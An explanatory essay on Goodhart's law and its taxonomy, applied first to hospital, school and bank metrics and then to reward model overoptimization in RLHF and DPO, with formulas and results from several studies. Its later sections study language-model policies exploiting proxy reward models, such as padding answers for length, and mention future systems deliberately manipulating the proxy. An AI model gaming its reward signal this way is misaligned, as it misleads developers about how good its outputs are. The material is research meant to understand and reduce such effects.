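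Suppose that among 1,000 people who see doctors often there are 20 strokes, and the records include 18 of them. Among 1,000 people who rarely see doctors there are 30 strokes, and the records include 12. A health service that used these records to decide whom to protect would choose the first group, although the second has more strokes. The service only selects people, so this is not causal Goodhart by the paper's definitions. It is arguably not a Goodhart effect at all, because the records were misleading before anyone relied on them. Neither rules against gaming nor more records of the same kind would help. The service would need better data, perhaps from following up a random sample of both groups.

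Their main case of gaming comes from English hospitals in the 2000s, which had targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled operations to move staff to the emergency department. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients said so in a survey. Some of this gap may come from patients who misremembered or started counting earlier.

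These are all cobra effects, but classifying them that way doesn't help the government choose a response. Cancelling operations does shorten emergency waits, but it causes harm that the target doesn't measure, so the government could count cancelled operations as well. Keeping patients in ambulances only delays the start of the measured wait, so the government could measure from when the ambulance arrives. The paper's subcategories don't separate the two tactics, since both are normal cobra effects. This supports grue_slinky's complaint that the adversarial category was too broad.

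The categories are more helpful with another of Thomas and Uminsky's examples, about teachers who inherit students with inflated scores. Suppose a class averages 80 one year and 70 the next, under a new teacher. The new teacher may be bad, but the class may also have been lucky the year before, or the previous teacher may have altered the answers. A school that considers only the first explanation may fire an honest teacher because a colleague cheated. The school can average scores over several years to reduce the effect of luck, but this won't help if teachers are tampering with the tests. In that case, it should retest students under supervision when they change teachers.

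Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people whom the metrics affect most. As an example of using several metrics, they cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and introduced seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. Using several metrics works well against regressional Goodhart if their errors are independent. If half the variance of each metric is noise, noise makes up only one fifth of the variance of the average of four such metrics.

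Using several metrics helps less when they share a flaw. In the stroke case, adding counts of prescriptions and hospital visits would again identify heavy users of health care. Talking to people who rarely see a doctor would be a better way to find this problem, so the recommendations about qualitative accounts and affected people may be more valuable there.

### Manheim's advice on designing metrics

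Manheim cited the taxonomy in the abstract of his 2018 working paper on less flawed metrics, to support the claim that some forms of the problem are unavoidable because of the nature of metrics. In a revised version, published in *Patterns* in October 2023, he cited it again for its distinct failures, then regrouped them under four causes: people use the data that are easiest to get, the metric correlates imperfectly with the goal, people misuse correlations in ways that create bad incentives, or the goal is unclear.

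The last of these fills a gap in the taxonomy, which assumes that the regulator has a coherent goal. A committee whose members want different things may not have one. The people running an education system may want curious students, employable graduates and informed citizens, and no single measure is likely to serve all three aims.

The rest of the regrouping is less tidy than the original. Manheim uses height and basketball to illustrate both imperfect correlation and the misuse of correlations, and warns under both headings against confusing correlation with causation. He also writes that correlation is not "commutative" when he means that it is not transitive. If sprinting speed has a correlation of 0.5 with athleticism, and athleticism has a correlation of 0.5 with success in a sport, then sprinting speed and success could have any correlation from −0.5 to 1. A proxy for a proxy may therefore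 be only weakly correlated with the goal, or even negatively correlated with it.

Manheim did not arrange his advice by the four mechanisms, but most of it fits them.

| Mechanism | Advice | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Find measures closer to the goal and combine several | Costs more and is harder to understand |
| Extremal | Set a fixed standard instead of rewarding the maximum, and review the metric regularly | People may do no more than the standard requires |
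| Causal | Work out how the measured quantity affects the goal before rewarding it | Takes time and expertise |
| Adversarial | Imagine how people would game the metric, keep it secret, choose it afterwards or randomise it | May seem unfair and weaken trust |

A fixed standard can reduce the pressure to go to extremes. Salespeople who get a bonus for reaching a target have less reason to alienate customers than those who earn more from every extra sale. But Manheim also gives an example of a limit that backfired. After regulators capped airline crews' working hours and required airlines to record them, the airlines tried to get as close to the cap as possible, and crews may have ended up more overworked than before.

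Manheim's example of a causal mistake is a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so bases part of the grade on the number of questions each student asks. Students then ask questions that add nothing or get in the way of learning. If the teacher had asked why questions and learning go together, she might have realised that interested students do more of both. She could also have caught the mistake by what Manheim calls "pre-gaming", imagining how people would exploit a metric before she introduced it.

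Keeping a metric secret works best if people understand the goal and the designer uses the metric only once, since people tend to work out what earns a reward. Choosing the metric afterwards makes it hard to prepare for, but the person choosing may pick one that favors friends or justifies a decision already made. Manheim suggests publishing a list of possible measures in advance and deciding later which to count.

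Random choice has a similar effect. If a health service judges each hospital on one of four measures picked at random, a hospital that fakes one measure benefits only a quarter of the time, while one that improves its care on all four always benefits. But a hospital that honestly improves on a single measure also benefits only a quarter of the time, so randomisation works best where good work raises all the measures together and cheating raises them one by one.

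Manheim expects that combining different measures will often make gaming harder, while Gai and colleagues worry that complicated rules make it easier. Both can be right, and Manheim acknowledges that complexity may make it harder for designers to spot how people will cheat. Much depends on who controls the inputs, since a bank that supplies the estimates for its own risk model has more to adjust as the model gets more detailed. A leverage ratio is also an additional measure, but the bank has less room to adjust it because the ratio doesn't use those estimates. Manheim points out that testing students in more subjects does nothing to prevent cheating on the tests.

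His last resort is to stop attaching rewards to the metric, or to stop measuring altogether. A company could use performance figures to pair its best employees with struggling ones, rather than to set bonuses. This removes much of the reason to game the figures, but only until someone attaches rewards to them. For example, Britain introduced a phonics check to identify young schoolchildren at risk of reading difficulties, but it soon became a way to judge their teachers and schools.

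## 2022: the categories applied to reward model overoptimization

None of the people who used the taxonomy in its first years could plot a Goodhart effect, because nobody can measure the real goal in schools, banks and hospitals. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton, three researchers at OpenAI, got around this by using an artificial goal that they could measure as easily as the proxy. They optimised language models against the proxy, recorded how the score on the goal changed, and interpreted the curves with Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories.

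The proxy was a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people can't judge every answer a language model produces in training, so developers collect a limited number of comparisons, in which people choose the better of two answers, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The language model, called the policy, then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If training goes on too long, the scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which Gao and his co-authors called overoptimization.

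### A model in place of the human raters

Measuring this precisely takes a great many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of the humans. They called it the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth.

First, a policy generated pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same ordinary written instruction. The researchers labelled the answer that the gold model scored higher as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they reserved a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. Then they optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

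"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" studies two ways of optimising against a proxy reward model. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt from the policy and selects the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy in many small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a sentence about potholes that damage vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gold scores for a single question fluctuate like this, and a clean trend appears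 only in the average over many questions. The pothole score also shows that the gold model is the standard only because the experiment treats it as one. Gao and colleagues listed as their main limitation that the experiment captures the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want.

### How far the policy has moved

To draw a curve, they needed a measure of how much optimisation had taken place. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For each answer y, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old probability, then average over the answers that the new policy writes:

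KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π₀ is the initial policy and π the optimised one. If the initial policy gives four answers equally often and the optimised one always gives the same answer, the KL divergence is log 4, or about 1.39.

In best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n. Rank all the answers the policy might write by their proxy score, and let u be an answer's position from 0 to 1. The initial policy produces every u equally often, while the best of n answers has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n. So

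KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10.0 for n = 60,000. The KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance, so the researchers took its square root, d = √KL, and expressed the gold score R as a function of d. They set R to zero for the initial policy. Two formulas fitted well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In the first formula, α is the rate at which the gold score rises at the start, and β determines how soon it turns down. The slope of R is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score.) The score returns to zero at d = α/β.

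If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the proxy had only normally distributed noise and a correlation of 0.8 with the gold score.

| Answers (n) | KL | d | Gold score by the formula | Gold score with normal noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 2.0 |
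| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 2.6 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 3.4 |

In this example, somebody who stopped at 1,000 answers would see a curve that had flattened but not yet fallen. Gao and colleagues similarly had no data beyond n = 1,000 when they chose the best-of-n formula. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula held. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because it is much harder to find a two-parameter curve that predicts new data than one that fits existing data.

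The reinforcement learning formula is more makeshift. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which cannot be right, and the researchers said that it probably fails near the origin. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which removes the problem, but the curve then extrapolated much worse. The gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) in the log d formula.

Larger proxies did better, and β for both methods and α for best-of-n changed roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so one could predict the peak for a proxy of a given size. For reinforcement learning, α was the same for all sizes. More training data also helped, though less regularly, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost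 the same divergence.

KL divergence was a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n to raise or lower the gold score by the same amount. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Developers often penalize KL divergence to stop a policy from straying too far. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

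### Four categories and two coefficients

Gao and colleagues assigned the categories to parts of their formulas. For regressional Goodhart, they used Garrabrant's model, in which the proxy is the goal plus independent noise. They proved the formula for the goal's expected value when the goal and the noise are both normally distributed, and an approximate version when the noise is confined to a very small range.

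With normal noise, as in the coach's trial, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, however hard anyone optimises. The last column of the table follows from this. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies between 1.30 and 1.35 times d standard deviations above the mean for every n in the table, so the gold score rises almost in a straight line as d increases. Normal noise only makes the line less steep. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports best-of-n simulations with normal error in which the true value kept rising up to n = 65,536.

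But the measured gold scores fell. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise violated their assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved. They chose the second explanation and attributed the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. As optimisation continues, the policy's answers become less like the proxy's training data, and the proxy scores them less accurately. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit. The researchers had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

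The proxy reward model's own score rose roughly in proportion to d, and "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets the difference between that slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. It interprets β as mostly extremal Goodhart, so it takes the smaller β of larger reward models to mean that they were more robust.

They treated causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart, because noise also correlates with the proxy without advancing the goal. Their example again involved length. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a proxy could learn to reward length, and choosing by the proxy would then produce longer answers that were no better. They expected causal Goodhart to look the same as regressional Goodhart in their data. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, which they defined as a policy actively manipulating the proxy,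 because their models were not capable enough.

### Does the reading fit?

Gao and colleagues chose their formulas because they fitted the data, and only then matched the coefficients with mechanisms. None of their runs isolated one mechanism, for example by adding noise of a known size to the gold scores, or by training the proxy on some of the strange answers that optimisation produces. The curves therefore show that something other than normally distributed noise was present, but not that it was extremal Goodhart. Heavy-tailed error could also make the gold score fall, and the paper doesn't report how the proxies' errors were distributed.

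The interpretation of α also has a problem. Before comparing scores, the researchers rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's degree of confidence as closely as possible, which removes most of the shortfall that regressional Goodhart would otherwise cause. In the example of the coach, whose trial scores were half luck, this would mean halving every score. A player who scored 4 would then have a score of 2 and an expected skill of 2, so there would be no shortfall even though the trial is as noisy as before. If noise were the only source of error, the rescaled proxy score and the gold score should rise at about the same rate, so a remaining difference in slope suggests some other error.

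The noise would still make α smaller than it would be if the same search used the gold model directly. Comparing the two values of α would measure regressional Goodhart better, and the researchers could have done this because they had the gold model.

The example of causal Goodhart in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" doesn't fit the definitions in the Manheim and Garrabrant paper it cites. Best-of-n sampling is pure selection, because the answers already exist when the proxy scores them. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the mistake as non-causal when a regulator who only selects overlooks a shared cause.

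The example also fails under its own assumptions. Suppose length and quality each equal informativeness plus an independent error with the same variance as informativeness, so that their correlation is 0.5. Then an answer two standard deviations longer than average will be, on average, one standard deviation better. Picking long answers works, just as picking towns by their ring sales did. It would stop working if somebody made the answers longer without adding information.

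Whether these experiments could contain causal Goodhart depends on whether one counts reinforcement learning as choosing among answers or as changing the policy that produces them. A policy that learns to pad its answers raises the proxy through length rather than quality, which is close to how Garrabrant first described causal Goodhart. But when reinforcement learning with a KL penalty works perfectly, it only makes high-scoring answers more common and low-scoring ones rarer among those the policy could already have given, which is selection. Gao and colleagues didn't need to settle this, since they expected the effect to be invisible in their data, but as a result causal Goodhart played no part in their analysis.

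Whether adversarial Goodhart was absent also depends on the definition. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy surely did not intend to exploit its reward model, but Manheim and Garrabrant include cobra effects in the adversarial category, and these require only an incentive and an agent that responds badly to it. Reinforcement learning rewards a policy for its score, so anyone who counts the policy as an agent could classify all the reinforcement learning runs as cobra effects, with extremal Goodhart causing the damage. Krakovna and Kumar had the same trouble placing the adversarial category.

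The distinction between regressional and extremal Goodhart therefore holds up best, or, more cautiously, the distinction between errors that only slow the improvement and errors that eventually reverse it. This distinction was useful because Strathern's wording of the law gives no reason to expect two different coefficients, or to ask which of them a larger reward model improves.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues tested the regressional part on its own. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. For every pair, they measured how much gold reward a policy gained when optimised against the proxy, as a share of what it gained when optimised against the gold model.

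If the only problem is normal noise, this share depends only on the correlation between proxy and gold. The correlation also determines the proxy's accuracy, which is how often it ranks two answers in the same order as the gold model. A correlation of r gives an accuracy of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so every proxy with 80% accuracy should achieve about 81% of the possible gain in best-of-n sampling. Wen and colleagues derived what regressional Goodhart with normal noise predicts about accuracy and overoptimization, but found that reward models with similar accuracy behaved quite differently. Over all pairs, the rank correlation between accuracy and the share of the gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

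They also found that the most informative test for best-of-n was whether the proxy could distinguish middling answers from poor ones. For reinforcement learning, which pushes the policy further, it was whether the proxy could distinguish very good answers from middling ones. This is consistent with the extremal reading, since a proxy's errors at the top of the quality range matter only once optimisation gets there. It does not prove that reading, because heavy-tailed noise would also cause most of its harm at the top.

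### What fresh labels change

If policies fail because they drift away from the answers on which the proxy was trained, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers, retrain the proxy and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this would help. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If a total distance d is split into k equal rounds, each round earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the sum is

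R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain over a single round is βd log k. They concluded that retraining doesn't affect whatever α captures, such as regressional Goodhart, but helps with whatever β captures.

If α is 1 and β is 0.4, a single round peaks at a distance of about 4.5 with a gold score of about 1.8. Four rounds that cover the same total distance would reach 4.3, because each stays on the steep early part of the curve. If each round continued to its own peak instead, the total would be four times 1.8, or 7.2. In general, k rounds would give k times the best score of one round, so the score would grow without limit as rounds were added. That growth can't continue indefinitely, and the researchers said that the result could hold only up to some number of rounds.

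The first conclusion follows from the assumptions more than from any evidence. If α is assumed to be the same in every round, retraining cannot change it. But each round adds new comparisons, and the same paper reports that proxies trained on more comparisons do better. A developer who keeps the old labels and adds the new ones should get a less noisy proxy, and so less regressional Goodhart.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the rounds without making those assumptions. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, much smaller proxies, and a gold model with 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The proxies became more robust from round to round, and overoptimization tended to shrink, as Gao and his co-authors had hoped. But for most methods the improvement levelled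 off after about three rounds, and every method they tried left some overoptimization after four.

Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all the rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Starting each round from the original policy was reliable but left less room for further improvement, while a policy carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early damage. The formula doesn't account for such damage because it treats every round as a fresh start on the same curve.

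### Overoptimization without a reward model

After 2022, some developers stopped training a separate reward model. Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) instead train the policy directly to make the preferred answer in each comparison more likely and the rejected one less likely. This change might seem to prevent overoptimization, since there is no longer a proxy score to exploit.

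Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summarising Reddit posts, with policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. In place of a gold score, they used the policy's win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4. With all three methods, the win rate again rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, though this pattern was weak or absent for the largest policy with one method. When the researchers let the policy move far from its starting point, it often did best after a quarter of the training data and then declined.

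Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula, which was developed for another method, to these results. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but they added that a quadratic in d (√KL) fitted about equally well. The best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), is a quadratic in d. Their data therefore support a hump in √KL but don't show which of the two formulas is better.

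They attribute the decline to a limited set of comparisons, which doesn't determine a single policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the initial policy makes them equally likely. The data contain two comparisons, one in which the first answer beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. DPO can learn from these only to make the first two answers equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time fits the comparisons perfectly, but so does one that gives each of them 1% of the time and the third answer, which nobody has judged, the other 98%.

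In the taxonomy's terms, this is very close to extremal Goodhart, and it shows that a proxy need not be a separate model. Rafailov and colleagues cited Manheim and Garrabrant for the general idea of describing overfitting as overoptimization, but used none of the categories.

Policies relied on length here too, and smaller ones relied on it more, perhaps because it was the simplest pattern in the data. But when the researchers added a correction for length to the training, the hump remained and may have got worse. If length had been the main flaw, as it is in both of Gao and his co-authors' examples, the correction should have helped.

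### The laws in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers soon adopted the gold-model method. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes overoptimization as a persistent problem in this setting and tests whether combining several proxies helps. Wolf and his co-authors also based their experiment on the method. Researchers have found the same rise and fall in the gold score across different models, tasks and training methods, and the pattern is now well established. Fewer independent studies have tested the formulas.

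One gap was the effect of data, which Gao and his co-authors had found harder to describe than the effect of model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, approached it with a theorem. Assume that gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, that a policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from the initial policy, and that it can learn about rewards only from M comparisons. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

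σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first part of the bound explains the square root that Gao and his co-authors had found by experiment. For any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This sum is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The argument doesn't involve a proxy, so the same limit applies even to a search that uses the gold rewards themselves. The square root therefore comes from the shape of the normal distribution.

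The second part of the bound grows very slowly. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 37%. Aouad and colleagues also concluded from the theorem that a developer should let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller limit wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

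They checked the dependence on data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. For each amount of data M, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers. This peak followed √log M closely and rose far more slowly than M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker. With the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. With the larger proxies, √log M fitted better.

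This theory accounts for the rise of the gold reward and its ceiling, but not for the fall. To show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues used an ideal proxy that equals the expected gold reward given all the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. This proxy is in effect the Bayes estimate that Demski and Garrabrant had recommended, and it is unattainable for the same reasons. The fall must come from the ways trained reward models differ from this ideal, the part Gao and his co-authors had assigned to β.

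The newest experiments also raise doubts about how to judge a reward model before training a policy with it. Many developers now use generative reward models, which are language models that compare two answers and write a verdict, sometimes after reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to compare short stories. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on Reddit users' votes. On a fixed set of stories, the judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often than those that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the judges that answered immediately reached higher gold ratings.

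With judges of 4 billion parameters, for example, the policy trained by the reasoning judge climbed to a rating of 803 and then dropped to 501, while the one trained by the quick judge reached 961. Even a policy trained by a reasoning judge with no special training was higher at the same point, at 542. The reasoning itself may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge had also been trained differently. A smaller check with a different gold model was inconclusive. But the result is hard to explain by normal noise alone, under which the more accurate judge should always produce the better policy. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equally good test results would hold up equally well under optimisation, and Raychev and colleagues give a good reason not to rely on it.

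All these experiments share two limits with the original. They use a model or a record of votes in place of people, so nobody has confirmed the formulas with fresh human judgments of optimised answers. The policies also had at most about 8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. Gao and colleagues advised caution in extrapolating their laws because they thought more capable systems might one day manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the laws could then stop holding.

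## After 2022: tests of the categories in theory and in practice

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in their gold scores mostly to extremal Goodhart, but heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are fairly common, could also have caused it. Over the next few years, several researchers worked out the effects of such noise in Garrabrant's simplest model, where the proxy equals the goal plus independent noise.

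### When noise cancels the benefit

The coach's trial scores are the sum of a player's skill and luck, which are independent and each have a standard deviation of 2 points. If both are normally distributed, half of any score is skill on average. Suppose instead that luck has the same standard deviation but follows a heavy-tailed distribution, here Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Expected skill with normal luck | Expected skill with heavy-tailed luck |
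|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.8 |

With heavy-tailed luck, the coach should prefer a player who scored 6 to one who scored 20. Only about one player in 3.5 million has a skill of 10 points or more, but luck exceeds 20 points in about one trial in 5,000, so almost everyone who scores 20 is a player of ordinary skill who got very lucky. If luck is normally distributed, it is almost never that extreme, and a player who scores 20 most likely has 10 points of skill and 10 of luck.

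El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved several results of this kind. They calculate the correlation between proxy and goal among the best-scoring options, as the share of options kept shrinks towards zero. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation falls to about zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and strong if it becomes negative, so that further optimisation does harm. Except in one worst case, they assume the noise is independent of the goal.

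If the goal and the noise are both normally distributed, the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. Among the 8% of drivers who passed the licensing test in the earlier example, the correlation between score and skill was 0.37. If the authority passed only the top-scoring driver in a million, the correlation would still be 0.18. The falling correlation does no harm here, because the average skill of those who passed would rise from 2.6 points to 7.0.

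Exponential noise is a borderline case. Suppose the goal is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the noise averages 0.1. Once selection keeps fewer than about 10% of the options, the average goal among those kept stays at 0.90, however strict the selection becomes. Exponential noise is memoryless, meaning that however much noise an option needs to reach the threshold, the expected amount beyond that is the same. A higher score therefore gives no more information about the goal.

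Power-law noise, whose probability falls only as a fixed power of its size, is worse. The larger the value such an error is known to exceed, the further it probably exceeds it. With one such distribution, errors of at least 10 average 15, and errors of at least 9 average 13.5. If the threshold is a score of 10, an option with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 10, so selected options with that goal average a score of 15. An option with a goal of 1 needs an error of only 9, so those selected average 14.5. The worse options have the higher average score, so goal and score are negatively correlated among the selected options. As selection gets stronger, the average goal rises, then falls back to its value before selection.

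El-Mhamdi and Hoang infer a rule of thumb for how selective people should be. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% may be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This rule seems far too strict. With the power law in their charts, a uniformly distributed goal and a correlation of 0.9, the average goal value of what is selected keeps improving until only about the top 10% are kept.

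When the goal also has a power-law tail and it is heavier than the noise's, an extreme score is excellent evidence of an extreme goal value. They conclude that the correlation becomes negative when the noise has the heavier tail. But the constant in their formula changes sign if the two exponents differ by less than 1, so the correlation then stays positive. Very good options are rarer than very large errors in that case, but they are good enough to keep the average up.

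They also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it shows, using a proxy that underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored about 56,500 on the goal, but the version with the highest proxy score reached only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, but the simulation shows that the version with the highest proxy score can do very badly on the goal even when the overall correlation is high.

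### What a KL penalty can do

Developers use a KL penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proved that this may not work if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed error, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

A policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the initial policy by making extremely large errors slightly more common. Suppose the initial policy gives answers whose error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 100 then occur once in a million answers. A new policy that produces them once in a hundred answers raises the average reward by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. If the new policy instead produces errors above 10,000 once in ten thousand answers, the average reward again rises by about 1.5, but the divergence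 is only 0.0017. This policy behaves exactly like the old one almost all the time, so the higher reward brings people practically no benefit.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. With a fixed penalty, the three researchers thought it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which might leave room for real improvement. They were more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. But when the error is normally distributed and independent of the goal, the penalty works as people hope, and relaxing it raises the goal without limit.

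One remedy is to cap the reward, but this can create a new error when the real goal is heavy-tailed, as profits in stock trading are. A reward with both a ceiling and a floor would give a trading system no incentive to seek the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, they examined two open models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. In most of their tests the rewards looked roughly normal, and one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would score very highly. A policy that, in 1% of its answers, used the best text they found would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. This evidence is indirect, because they measured the rewards and not the errors in them.

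If these two models are typical, heavy-tailed noise doesn't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. The three researchers suspected that the errors depended on the goal, because answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes may also have features that people dislike. They couldn't rule out that a better search would find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models had them.

### Errors that depend on the goal

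*Catastrophic Goodhart* includes an example of how dependence can stop progress even without heavy tails. Suppose the goal is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for options whose goal is between −1 and 1, and there is no error for any other option. An option can only score 10 if its goal is 10, which practically never happens, or if it is a middling option with an error of 9 or more, which is rare but far likelier. At very high scores, the average goal therefore approaches 1 and goes no further. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the best of the middling options need the least luck.)

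Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, set out to drop the assumption of independence. They also redefined the terms to give more weight to what happens to the goal, whereas the 2024 definitions depend mainly on the correlation among the selected options. Under the new definitions, Goodhart's law is benign if the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum.

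| Error | Average goal under extreme selection | 2024 name | 2025 name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and independent | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Power law and independent, with a bounded goal | Rises, then returns to where it started | Strong | Weak |
| Heavy-tailed, and larger when the goal is low | Falls to its minimum | Infinite, in a similar case | Strong |

The new names are better for most purposes, since people who use a proxy usually care about the goal, not the correlation. But readers who see a case called "weak" or "strong" have to check which paper the word comes from.

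Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the kind of Goodhart effect when goal and error both have light tails. They proved this only for a goal and an error that are jointly normal, which means that any dependence between them follows a straight line. In that case the average goal among options that score above a high threshold m is about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Since a + c is the covariance of the goal with the proxy, harder selection helps whenever the proxy correlated positively with the goal to begin with. The example with the middling options also has light tails, but its dependence does not follow a line and the goal gets stuck at 1. So light tails are not enough to make dependent errors safe.

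Their second result is about a goal that averages 1 and can't fall below 0, with an error that tends to be large when the goal is low. If the smallest possible error is 1 and the threshold is 10, the average goal of the selected options is about 0.01 for one heavy-tailed error and 0.0001 for another with a lighter tail. The lighter tail does more harm here, the reverse of the usual pattern, because a large error is stronger evidence of a very low goal when large errors are rarer.

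### Is regressional Goodhart still the most benign?

Garrabrant considered regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four mechanisms and advised people who faced only that one to choose the option with the highest proxy value. This advice can be wrong when the noise is heavy-tailed, even if every option is equally noisy.

A weaker version of the claim is still true. If the noise is independent of the goal, whatever its shape, the options above any threshold are on average at least as good as the options in general, because a better option needs less luck to pass the threshold. Independent noise can cancel all the gains from selection, but it can't make selection worse on average than choosing at random, so worse results must have another cause.

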